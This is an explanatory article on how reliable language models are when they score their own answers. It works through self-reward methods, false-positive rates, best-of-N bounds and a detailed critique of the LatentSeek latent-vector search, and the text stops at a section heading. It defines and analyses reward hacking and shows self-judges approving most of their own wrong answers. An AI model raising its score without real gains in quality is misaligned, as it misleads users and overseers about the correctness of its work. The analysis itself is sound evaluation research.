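# How reliable language models are as judges of their own outputs when those outputs are optimised to score well

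## How a language model can score its own answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It can write an answer to a question, and it can also write an assessment of an answer when given both the question and the answer. Developers often use these assessments in place of human graders or answer keys, which cost money and do not exist for many questions. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the signals that steer language models, lists self-rewarding, where a model critiques its own outputs, as one of five sources of automated feedback. The others are separately trained models, fixed rules, knowledge bases and tools such as compilers.

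A *candidate* is one complete answer from a model, which a procedure may score, keep or discard. A *judge* is a language model prompted to score or accept a candidate, and a *reference-free judge* sees the question and the candidate but not the correct answer. A *self-reward* is a model's score for its own candidate, used to steer a search or a training run. Optimising for self-reward favours any candidate that scores high, including those the judge scored high by mistake.

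### From tokens to candidates

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this distribution the model's *policy*, the standard term from reinforcement learning. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends.

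Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question yields the same answer every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. Self-scoring needs the variety that sampling provides. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a model with only its greedy answer gains nothing from checking it, since it has no better candidate to switch to.

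### Three kinds of score

The score that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives to the text. Suppose an answer has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. Their product, 0.036, is the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers almost always have smaller products, so researchers usually average over tokens. *Perplexity*, for example, is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. Here it is about 2.3, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Fluent, familiar text has low perplexity even when it repeats a popular misconception, which limits the measure as a guide to truth.

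A second way to score an answer is to ask the model whether it is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. Their score, P(True), was the probability that the model gave to "(A)" as its next token. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on trivia, arithmetic, code and mathematics. The largest model's answers were right much more often when P(True) was above one half than they were overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were mostly near 50%, and it took about twenty examples for them to match how often the answers were right reasonably well.

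The judge can also write out its verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for a step-by-step analysis followed by a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) contains an early version that also supplies a reference answer for the judge to compare against before grading, so a judge with that prompt is no longer reference-free. Written grades bunch at the top of the scale. When Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common grade was 10 for every model. A search can't use such grades to choose among the candidates that get a 10.

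The third option is to compare candidates or grade them against a list. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two candidates, and a knockout tournament of these comparisons produces a winner. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that a pairwise judge gives no value to a single answer and that the order of presentation can sway it. A rubric avoids both problems. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria and distinguish holistic grading (one overall judgement), analytic grading (a score for each of several dimensions) and atomic grading (a yes or no on each small point). A program can turn atomic grades into one score by dividing the total weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight of all criteria. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the candidate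 fails only the second criterion, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Rubric scores also show which of two candidates the judge prefers, whereas a preference alone does not show which criteria the loser failed, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes.

These methods overlap little in what they measure. Song and colleagues found generally low correlations between the scores that one 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answers by different methods. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2, filtering by the probability of "Correct" raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, filtering by written grade raised it by 2.8, and keeping only the answers that passed both filters raised it by 7.7.

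### Why checking might be easier than answering

The case for self-scoring is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku takes search, while checking a completed grid only requires reading each row, column and box. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that something similar can hold for facts. People recognise names that they cannot recall, and a model checking a fact only has to choose between "true" and "false", whereas a model stating the fact must get a whole sequence of tokens right.

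Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, filtered them by the model's own score and measured how much accuracy rose, a quantity they call the generation–verification gap. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% unaided, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, so checking was too hard for them even though sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle. On trivia questions, filtering changed even the largest version's accuracy of 41% by less than one percentage point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can neither produce the right answer nor recognise it.

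Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own work, and gains were smaller on knowledge tests than on mathematics and logic. The better a model was at answering, the more likely it was to accept its own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain so little from a separate check because their outputs often include checking already, so the remaining errors have passed one check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

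In a 2026 study, Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, about basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. That is a useful gap between producing and judging answers on pure recall, where Song and colleagues had found none. The results may differ partly because of how well the training data cover the facts. In controlled training runs on eight small open models, Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to recognise a new fact before they can produce it, and that the gap usually closes as they see the fact more often.

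But the wrong basketball scores were also correct scores that the researchers had altered. A model judging its own outputs faces a harder test, because the wrong answers are ones it has just generated. Kadavath and colleagues found signs of this, as models of every size could sort right from wrong more easily in samples from smaller models. A model can also keep accepting outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained their small models on a changed fact, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this on weekly music charts, where they were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week.

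### Counting a judge's mistakes

Two rates describe a judge that accepts or rejects. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Let a be the share of candidates that are correct. Then a·TPR of all candidates are correct and accepted, while (1 − a)·FPR are wrong and accepted. Nothing else gets through, so the acceptance rate is

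p = a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR.

A language model scoring its own answers can accept most of the wrong ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its written reasoning, which held accuracy down to 20.9%. The same model then judged the answers without an answer key and accepted 96.4% of the correct ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones.

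Of 1,000 such answers, 209 are correct and 791 are wrong. The judge accepts about 201 of the correct answers and 515 of the wrong ones, so 72% of the 716 it accepts are wrong. Although the judge rejects very few correct answers, its approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones to begin with. The *judge–truth gap* is the share of answers accepted minus the share correct, which here is 0.716 − 0.209, or about 0.51. It can never exceed the share of wrong answers.

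Filtering still raises accuracy to 28% among accepted answers, seven points above the starting level, and it helps whenever the TPR exceeds the FPR. Lu and colleagues call this improvement *verifier gain* and found that it predicts fairly well what happens when a model keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. The reliability of an accepted answer depends as much on a, the share of candidates that are correct, as on the judge. With the same two rates and 90% of candidates correct, only 7% of accepted answers would be wrong. The basketball figures for GPT 5.4 give an acceptance rate of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.46, with 13% of accepted answers wrong. This assumes, generously, that the model would catch its own errors as often as it caught those the researchers invented.

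### Optimisation pressure

That assumption matters because a judge's false-positive rate depends on which wrong candidates it scores, and a search changes which ones those are. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a procedure selects or changes candidates to raise their score. In the formula above, the acceptance rate can rise because a rises, which is the intended result, or because the FPR rises while a stays the same. The second case is *reward hacking*, a rise in the score without a matching rise in the quality it was meant to measure. This can happen without any intention on the model's part.

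The simplest way to optimise answers for a high score is *best-of-N*, which samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much this selection changes the distribution of the model's answers. It is calculated by taking the ratio of each returned answer's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the model, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio over returned answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Zero nats means no change, and one nat means that returned answers are typically e, or about 2.7, times as probable as they were before selection.

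For best-of-N this distance is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N nats.

The formula can be derived by replacing each possible answer with its percentile u in the model's own distribution of scores, from 0 to 1. If no two answers tie, a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of N samples has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the expression above. For N = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. For N = 4 it is 0.64, and for N = 1,000 only 5.91, so drawing more samples moves the selected answers away from the model's usual behaviour only slowly.

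Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs and the score favours one, selection can at most return that one every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original distribution, however large N becomes. A yes-or-no judge limits the distance in the same way, while finer scores can let selection move the distribution further. On a question where the yes-or-no judge accepts 71.6% of candidates, choosing at random among the accepted ones moves the distribution by at most log(1/0.716), about 0.33 nats.

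The bound also depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and another for the reverse divergence, N − 1 − log N, which is 12.2 nats at N = 16. A distance in nats does not show whether the answers moved closer to the truth.

### Searching and training

Best-of-N is a form of search at test time. It uses extra computation on one question without changing the model's weights, the parameters learned in training. Training instead uses the scores to change the weights, which alters every later answer. If the same weights are also used for judging, training changes the judge too.

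Best-of-N also has a built-in safeguard, since it can return only text that the model has sampled. Other procedures, such as LatentSeek, lack it. LatentSeek leaves the weights unchanged but adjusts the model's internal vectors for each question, which the log N bound does not cover. Its candidates can move away from text the model would normally write, which is called *drift from fluent text*. Zeng and colleagues warn of a related problem, that more search at test time can make results worse because the scoring model is given text from a different distribution than the one it learned from.

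## LatentSeek: using a model's own verdict to steer a search

Before a language model picks each token, it computes a list of a few thousand numbers called a *latent vector*. The model's output layer turns this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers normally don't edit these vectors. In *Seek in the Dark*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed LatentSeek, a method that edits them separately for each question, using the model's score for its own answer as the guide.

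### The search step by step

The search starts from an ordinary chain of thought, written reasoning that leads to an answer. The program saves the latent vectors for the opening of this text, typically the first 20% of its tokens (a fraction the paper calls ρ). The model then scores its whole answer from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). If the score is above a set threshold, the program keeps the answer and ends the search without changing anything.

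Otherwise the program shifts the stored vectors by an amount that depends on the score. It picks the most probable token for each shifted vector to form a new opening, and the model writes the rest of the answer as usual. For a 200-token answer with ρ at 0.2, the search sets the first 40 tokens and the model writes about 160. The model then scores the new answer, and the cycle repeats until a score passes the threshold or the search has run about ten rounds.

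Editing the opening works better than editing the middle, because everything after the opening depends on it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, edits to the opening raised average accuracy by 12.7 percentage points over the plain chain of thought, while edits that began 40% of the way in raised it by 5.2. In one comparison, accuracy fell for five of the six models as ρ, the share of the text edited, rose past 0.2. Li and colleagues warn that too many edits can leave incoherent text, which the model scores less reliably.

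*Seek in the Dark* doesn't make clear which answer the program finally returns. The paper's pseudocode uses an undefined symbol for the returned answer, and the project page adds only that the final output comes with its score. The loop overwrites the current answer in every round and stores no earlier ones, so it presumably returns the latest. If the search ends because a score passed the threshold, the latest answer is also the highest-scoring one. If the rounds run out, it may score worse than an answer the search has already discarded, including the original. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

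### The four checks behind the score

The score combines the replies to four prompts that Li and colleagues took from *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025). Lifshitz's team built "aspect verifiers", language models that are each prompted to check one aspect of a candidate and reply True or False. Their method scores each candidate by the share of verifiers that approve it and keeps the best of 16.

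In one experiment by Lifshitz and colleagues, the verifiers and the candidates came from the same model. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 69% to 76% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and from 52.7% to 59% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, but neither model improved on a programming test. The researchers had picked the best set of verifiers for each subject using questions with known answers. The verifiers also judged only text that the model had sampled normally.

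LatentSeek uses these four checks, with weights that apply in most of the experiments:

| Check | What the prompt asks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Is the final answer correct? (The judge must not analyse the steps.) | 1 |
| Understanding | Does the solution read the problem correctly and answer the right question? | 1 |
| Calculations | Does each calculation come out the same when the judge redoes it? | 2 |
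| Completeness | Does the solution reach a clear, final answer? | 2 |

Only one of the six points of weight depends directly on whether the answer is right. If a failed check lowers the score by its share of the weight, an answer that fails only the final-answer check scores about −0.17. An answer that passes the checks for arithmetic and a definite result can't score below −0.33, even if the judge finds that the answer is wrong and that the solution is based on a misreading of the problem. Li and colleagues counted any score above −0.2 as positive when they compared the scores with the true answers, so an answer can pass even when the judge has marked it incorrect.

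A narrow check can also approve a wrong answer because it finds no error of the kind it checks for. In an example from Lifshitz and colleagues, a verifier for unit conversions approved a wrong solution to a problem that had no units to convert. Three of the five verifiers caught the error, so the majority vote was still right. LatentSeek's completeness prompt has a similar gap. It gives "final answer: 8", with no question attached, as an example of a pass.

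For some models, Li and colleagues added a reward for writing the answer in the required format. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, under one of the two answer prompts, this reward had a weight of 3, a third of the new total weight. So the score in those runs measured format as well as the model's rating of its own answer.

### From a score to a change in the vectors

The aim of the update is to raise the expected score. Write z for the stored vectors, x for a whole answer, R(x) for its score and π(x | z) for the probability that the model writes x, given z and the question. The expected score is

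J(z) = Σ π(x | z) · R(x),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The gradient of J with respect to z, written ∇J, is the direction in which J rises fastest. The scores don't depend on z except through the choice of answer, so ∇J is the sum of R(x) · ∇π(x | z). The gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(x | z) · R(x) · ∇ log π(x | z).

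This is an average over the answers the model might write, and a program can estimate it from a sample. The technique, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token. For the tokens in the edited opening, each term is log π(x_t | z_t), which involves only the vector at position t. The terms for the rest of the answer depend on the earlier tokens and contain no stored vector, so their gradient is zero. What remains for each position is the rule

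new z_t = old z_t + η · R(x) · ∇ log π(x_t | z_t),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Because LatentSeek uses greedy decoding, a single answer stands in for the whole average.

The rule treats the stored vectors as independent, although in an unedited model each one depends on the tokens before it. Li and colleagues argue that the search would otherwise concentrate on the first token, because every later token depends on it. Independence also means that the program only has to work back through the output layer to compute the gradient. They estimate that for Llama 3.1 8B this takes less than 1% of the computation needed to write an answer.

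But the gradient then contains no information about how a different opening would change the rest of the answer. All the stored vectors also share one score. If the model makes an arithmetic slip at token 150, the update still changes the vectors for the first 40 tokens.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model must answer 7 × 8 with one token, and its vocabulary contains only 54, 58 and 56. For simplicity, let the latent vector have one number per token, in that order, with values (2, 1, 0). The output layer raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, which gives 54 a probability of 0.67, 58 a probability of 0.24 and 56 a probability of 0.09. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, 54.

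In this setting, the first component of the gradient of log π(54) is one minus the probability of 54, and the other two are minus the probabilities of the other tokens, so it is (0.33, −0.24, −0.09). Suppose the judge rejects 54 with a score of −1 and the learning rate is 1. The vector becomes (1.67, 1.24, 0.09), which gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11. The probability of 54 falls, as it should, but most of the lost probability goes to the runner-up, 58, which is also wrong.

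After a second rejection, 58 is the most probable token. If the judge rejects 58 as firmly as it rejected 54, the search goes back and forth between the two and reaches 56 after the seventh update. If the judge accepts 58 by mistake, the search ends with a wrong answer. A milder score only slows the search. With −0.5 instead of −1, 58 takes three updates to overtake 54.

The full average would have done better. If 54 and 58 score −1 and 56 scores 0, the expected score is −0.91. The exact gradient for each token is its probability times the difference between its score and the expected score. This gives (−0.06, −0.02, +0.08), so only the correct token, 56, gains. But computing this gradient requires scoring all three answers, and LatentSeek scores one per round.

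### What a score that is never positive can do

Li and colleagues deliberately chose a scale with no positive scores, running from −1 to 0. Under greedy decoding, a positive score would make the current tokens even more probable, and the model would write the same text again. A negative score pushes each vector away from its current token but doesn't indicate a better one. A score of zero makes the gradient zero and leaves the vectors unchanged. On this reading of the update rule, the verdict mainly determines how strongly the vectors are pushed and when the search stops, and the replacement tokens are mostly those to which the model already gave high probability.

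The size of the score probably matters less than the formula suggests. All the self-reward runs used Adam, an optimiser that divides each change by a running estimate of its usual size. In the first round, this division cancels the size of the score, so each number in a vector moves by about the learning rate (0.03 in most runs) whether the score was −0.17 or −1. The size of the change can vary in later rounds, but GSM8K and MATH-500 questions took only about one round on average.

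Adam also removes a safeguard. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the gradient is close to zero, so the plain rule hardly moves that token's vector. Adam's division makes the vector move about as far as any other, which may contribute to the garbled openings that LatentSeek sometimes produces.

Li and colleagues consider the score essential for guiding the search. Accuracy was much lower when they used a constant score of −1, but a constant score also removes the signal to stop.

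### How much accuracy rose

Li and colleagues ran the main tests on five open models: Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the 500 harder problems of MATH-500, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students. In one prompt they asked for the final answer in a box, and in another they asked for JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

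The researchers compared LatentSeek with plain chain of thought and three other methods. Best-of-3 uses the same self-reward as LatentSeek to choose among three answers, self-reflection has the model revise its own answer, and self-consistency takes the most common of three answers. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the five models, in percent.

| Benchmark and prompt | Chain of thought | Best-of-3 | Self-reflection | Self-consistency | LatentSeek |
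|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 75.8 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 62.0 | 67.4 | 61.8 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024, boxed | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 |

LatentSeek came first or joint first in all 30 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, but the gains varied widely. On GSM8K with the boxed prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 78.5% with LatentSeek and to 72.9% with best-of-3. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.5% with LatentSeek, a gain of six questions out of 1,319. With the JSON prompt, it gained twelve questions. On MATH-500 with the boxed prompt, Qwen2.5-14B gained 2.8 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.8.

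The 14-billion-parameter model had little room to improve on GSM8K, but its judge also accepted most answers without edits. With the boxed prompt, the search averaged 0.05 rounds per question, so it edited at most about one answer in twenty. Since 8% of the first answers were wrong, at least three in ten of those wrong answers passed the first check. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding across 37 models that better problem-solvers are more likely to accept their own mistakes.

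Some of LatentSeek's largest gains probably have more to do with format than with mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68.1% of GSM8K when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 15.3% when it asked for JSON. The questions were the same, so most of the extra failures were probably answers in the wrong format. LatentSeek raised the JSON figure to 44.2%, its largest gain, but switching to the boxed-answer prompt would have helped more. That run also used a learning rate of 10, over 300 times the usual value, and its answers were almost four times as long as the originals. Steps that large may do little more than replace the opening of the answer with a very different one and let the model try again.

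The paper's introduction highlights a 15.2-point lead over best-of-N on GSM8K, which also comes from the JSON prompt. With the boxed prompt, the lead was 2.8 points. In another test with the JSON prompt, Li and colleagues gave best-of-N ten candidates, and LatentSeek still led by 10.5 points on average. Without the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average lead falls to 3.9 points.

Part of LatentSeek's lead on MATH-500 may come from how it picks tokens. Best-of-N needs sampling to get different candidates, while LatentSeek uses greedy decoding. When Li and colleagues ran LatentSeek with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, its average over the five models fell to 60.9% with the boxed prompt and 47.3% with the JSON prompt, about the same as best-of-3.

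Methods without search can also come close to LatentSeek on easier problems. With a few worked examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.4% on GSM8K, against 83.7% for LatentSeek. On the harder MATH-500, the worked examples gave 42.5%, against 54.6% for LatentSeek.

The AIME results rest on only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so the rise from 4% to 10% amounts to fewer than two extra problems per model, and at least one baseline tied with LatentSeek in seven of the ten combinations. The newest model in the paper, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 2025, did far better on the same problems. With the boxed prompt, it solved 19 unaided, 19 with best-of-N and 22 with LatentSeek. With the JSON prompt, the counts were 12, 16 and 17. Li and colleagues had too little computing power to test models above 14 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the method works with the much stronger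 models of 2026.

### The analogy with interactive proofs

Changing each token independently seems like a serious restriction, since the words of a sentence depend on one another. Li and colleagues defend it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In a multi-prover interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions several provers with unlimited computing power. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 when the provers answer well, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 however they answer. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1990 that such a verifier can settle every problem in NEXP, a very large class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check directly.

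In the analogy, each edited token is a prover that can send only one token. The original chain of thought is the meeting at which the provers agree on a strategy, and the verifier is the model as it finishes the answer and scores it. Li and colleagues prove that limiting each prover to a short message does not weaken the proof system, as long as the number of provers can grow with the size of the problem. So in principle, a good enough verifier can make up for the tokens' independence.

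They present this only as a "heuristic guideline". The proof leaves out the gradient updates, so it can't guarantee that the search will reach the required tokens. The theorem also requires a verifier that rarely accepts false claims, even from provers trying to fool it. In Zhou's test, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers to school mathematics problems, even though no search had selected those answers to score well.

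## What LatentSeek shows about the verdict as text becomes incoherent

LatentSeek's edits often turn the opening of an answer into broken English. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model was asked how far a train travels over two days. Its ordinary answer began "To solve this problem, we need to break it down into steps" and gave the wrong distance, 197.5 miles. After LatentSeek's search, the answer began "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two andLet" and gave the right distance, 230 miles. If a model judges such text less reliably than fluent text, the search could make the judgements that guide it less reliable.

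### Why the openings break

LatentSeek shifts each stored vector as if it didn't depend on the tokens before it. If the search replaces "To" with "Let" at the start of an answer, the second vector still encodes what could follow "To".

The two openings in the train example match almost word for word. "We" became "let" and "need" became "'ll", probably because "let's" and "we'll" were both likely alternatives at those points in the original sentence. Each replacement fits its original neighbour, but together they make "let'll". Doubled words such as "calculate calculate" probably arise similarly, when one position switches to the word already in the next position.

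The incoherent text is mostly confined to the edited opening, after which the model writes normally and becomes fluent again. An answer about software downloads starts with "First solve the total downloads of downloads" and ends with a correct sum, 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. Li and colleagues conclude from such cases that the best reasoning paths for a model differ from human ones. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem in the fluent part, and the incoherent opening only diverts it from the wrong reasoning it first produced. All seven of their examples are successes, so they don't show how often an incoherent opening led to a wrong answer that the judge then accepted.

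The judge has little basis for penalising this kind of damage. None of LatentSeek's four checks tests whether the text makes sense, and an opening without arithmetic contains nothing for the calculation check to reject.

### Editing more of the answer

Li and colleagues warn that too many edits make the score unreliable. If so, accuracy should fall as the share of the answer edited (ρ) rises. They measured how accuracy changes with ρ for six models.

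| Model | Accuracy as ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Creeps up until 0.6, dips at 0.8, always above 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best at 0.2, then falls steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Falls over the whole range |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nearly level, with a gentle fall after 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Best at 0.2 by a small margin, then a modest fall |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Climbs steeply to 0.2, then drops steeply to its lowest point at 0.8 |

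Most of these curves fit the warning, but worse judging is only one possible cause. With ρ at 0.8, the search sets 160 tokens of a 200-token answer and leaves the model 40 to recover. Even a perfect judge might then have no correct candidate to accept.

The flat curves are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B look robust, but LatentSeek edited their answers least on GSM8K, averaging between 0.05 and 0.24 updates per question, depending on the model and prompt. When the judge accepts the first answer, ρ has no effect.

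Repeating the test with a *perfect reward*, computed from the known correct answer, would help separate the two causes. If accuracy still fell as ρ rose, the writing would be the cause. Li and colleagues used the perfect reward only with ρ at 0.1 or 0.2. Their appendices don't sort the judge's errors by how coherent the text was, so the warning remains plausible but untested.

### How often the judge was wrong

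The most direct evidence on the verdict comes from GSM8K with the JSON prompt, where Li and colleagues compared the verdict on every candidate the search visited with the true answer. The two agreed for 82.7% of candidates on average, ranging from 77.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 89.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Agreement combines two kinds of success. With a as the share of candidates that are correct, it equals

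a·TPR + (1 − a)·(1 − FPR).

If 80% of candidates are correct and the judge accepts 95% of those, 82.7% agreement with the truth means that it also accepts about two thirds of the wrong ones. A judge that ignores the answer can do just as well. Qwen2.5-14B got 91.8% of its first answers right with this prompt, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the truth on 91.8% of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 15.3% right, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 84.7%. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues' figures also cover edited candidates, but neither model's agreement is high enough to show that its judge could tell right from wrong.

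Li and colleagues don't report true-positive or false-positive rates, but their other figures put a lower limit on false approvals. Any question that ends without approval uses all ten updates, so the share of such questions can't exceed the average number of updates divided by ten. With Qwen2-7B on MATH-500, the average was 0.72 updates, so at most 7.2% of questions ended without approval. The judge therefore approved at least 92.8% of the final answers, while 44.8% of all final answers were correct, which puts the judge–truth gap at 0.48 or more.

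The same calculation for all six models on MATH-500, with the JSON prompt, gives these limits:

| Model | Average updates | Final answers approved (at least) | Final answers correct | Judge–truth gap (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 96.9% | 9.8% | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.72 | 92.8% | 44.8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.19 | 78.1% | 34.4% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.65 | 83.5% | 47.0% | 0.36 |
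| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 90.2% | 57.6% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.49 | 95.1% | 71.0% | 0.24 |

So these judges approved most answers, often before the search had damaged any text. Mistral-7B is the clearest example. On GSM8K with the boxed prompt, it averaged 0.08 updates per question, so its judge approved at least 92% of the first answers, although only 23% were right. Its false-positive rate on unedited text was therefore about 90% or more. LatentSeek raised its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, whereas the same search with the perfect reward reached 66.0%. The search could often have found a correct answer, but the judge's approval ended it too early.

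### What a perfect reward measures

The perfect reward in these tests was 0 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. Replacing self-reward with the perfect reward raised average accuracy across five models and both prompts from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K, from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500, and from 8.6% to 13.0% on AIME 2024. The mean gain over the three benchmarks was 10.7 percentage points.

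A search with a perfect reward stops at the first correct answer, so its accuracy is the share of questions where it visited a correct candidate. The reward doesn't indicate which way to move, and Li and colleagues describe the search as close to blind exploration. The 10.7 points therefore measure the correct answers within reach that the self-reward missed, and aren't evidence that the search was moving towards correct answers.

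Blind exploration can produce impressive scores if it gets enough attempts. Li and colleagues let Qwen2.5-1.5B make up to 256 updates per question with the perfect reward. It scored 82.8% on MATH-500, close to the 85.5% they list for OpenAI's o1-preview, and 23.3% on AIME, or seven of 30 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed up to 256 different numbers per problem, stopping when one matched the answer key, would solve between seven and eight problems on average.

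The difference between the two rewards also shows up over time. When Li and colleagues plotted accuracy on GSM8K against the number of rounds, the perfect-reward curve kept rising, while the self-reward curve rose fast and then levelled off. They put this plateau down to the judge's limited accuracy, and a simple model reproduces it. Suppose that each new candidate is correct with probability a, whatever came before, and that the search stops at the first approval. The approved answer is then correct with probability

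a·TPR / (a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR).

The number of rounds doesn't appear in this expression, so extra rounds get more questions approved without making an approval more trustworthy. With the rates Zhou measured for Qwen3-4B (a = 0.209, TPR = 0.964, FPR = 0.651), accuracy levels off at 28%, and over 99% of questions reach an approval within four candidates. A perfect reward would find a correct answer among eleven candidates 92% of the time. The gap between these two accuracy figures is smaller in practice, because questions differ in difficulty and successive candidates resemble each other. Li and colleagues report that accuracy eventually rose past the plateau, presumably on questions whose answers the judge was still rejecting.

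### What happens without the verdict

When Li and colleagues replaced the self-reward with a constant score of −1, average accuracy on GSM8K with the JSON prompt was 63.0%, compared with 77.2% with self-reward. Without a signal to stop, the program presumably edited every answer ten times, including those that were already correct. The 14-point difference therefore combines the benefit of having a stopping signal with any benefit from using the score to guide the edits.

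In the constant-score runs, Qwen2-7B lost 5.0 points compared with plain chain of thought, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.9 and Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.1, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.9. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which struggled with the JSON format, gained 14.2. If these runs did go through ten rounds, models can solve most problems about as well after an opening damaged by heavy editing as after a fluent one, at least when the opening is a fifth of the text or less.

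In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the vectors once and let the model write the rest. On GSM8K, this gave about 72% with the boxed prompt and 61% with the JSON prompt, close to plain chain of thought and well below LatentSeek's 83.3% and 77.2%. They credit the difference to the gradient. But the noisy version made only one attempt and used no judge, while LatentSeek made up to ten further attempts and stopped once the judge's score was high enough. A fairer control would try random directions repeatedly and keep the judge.

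One comparison does favour the self-reward. When Li and colleagues steered the search with a separately trained reward model instead, average accuracy on GSM8K with the JSON prompt reached only 64.8%. For Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, searching with the reward model gave lower accuracy than not searching at all. Training a model to score answers evidently didn't make it a better guide for the search than the model that wrote them.

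### LatentSeek in later tests

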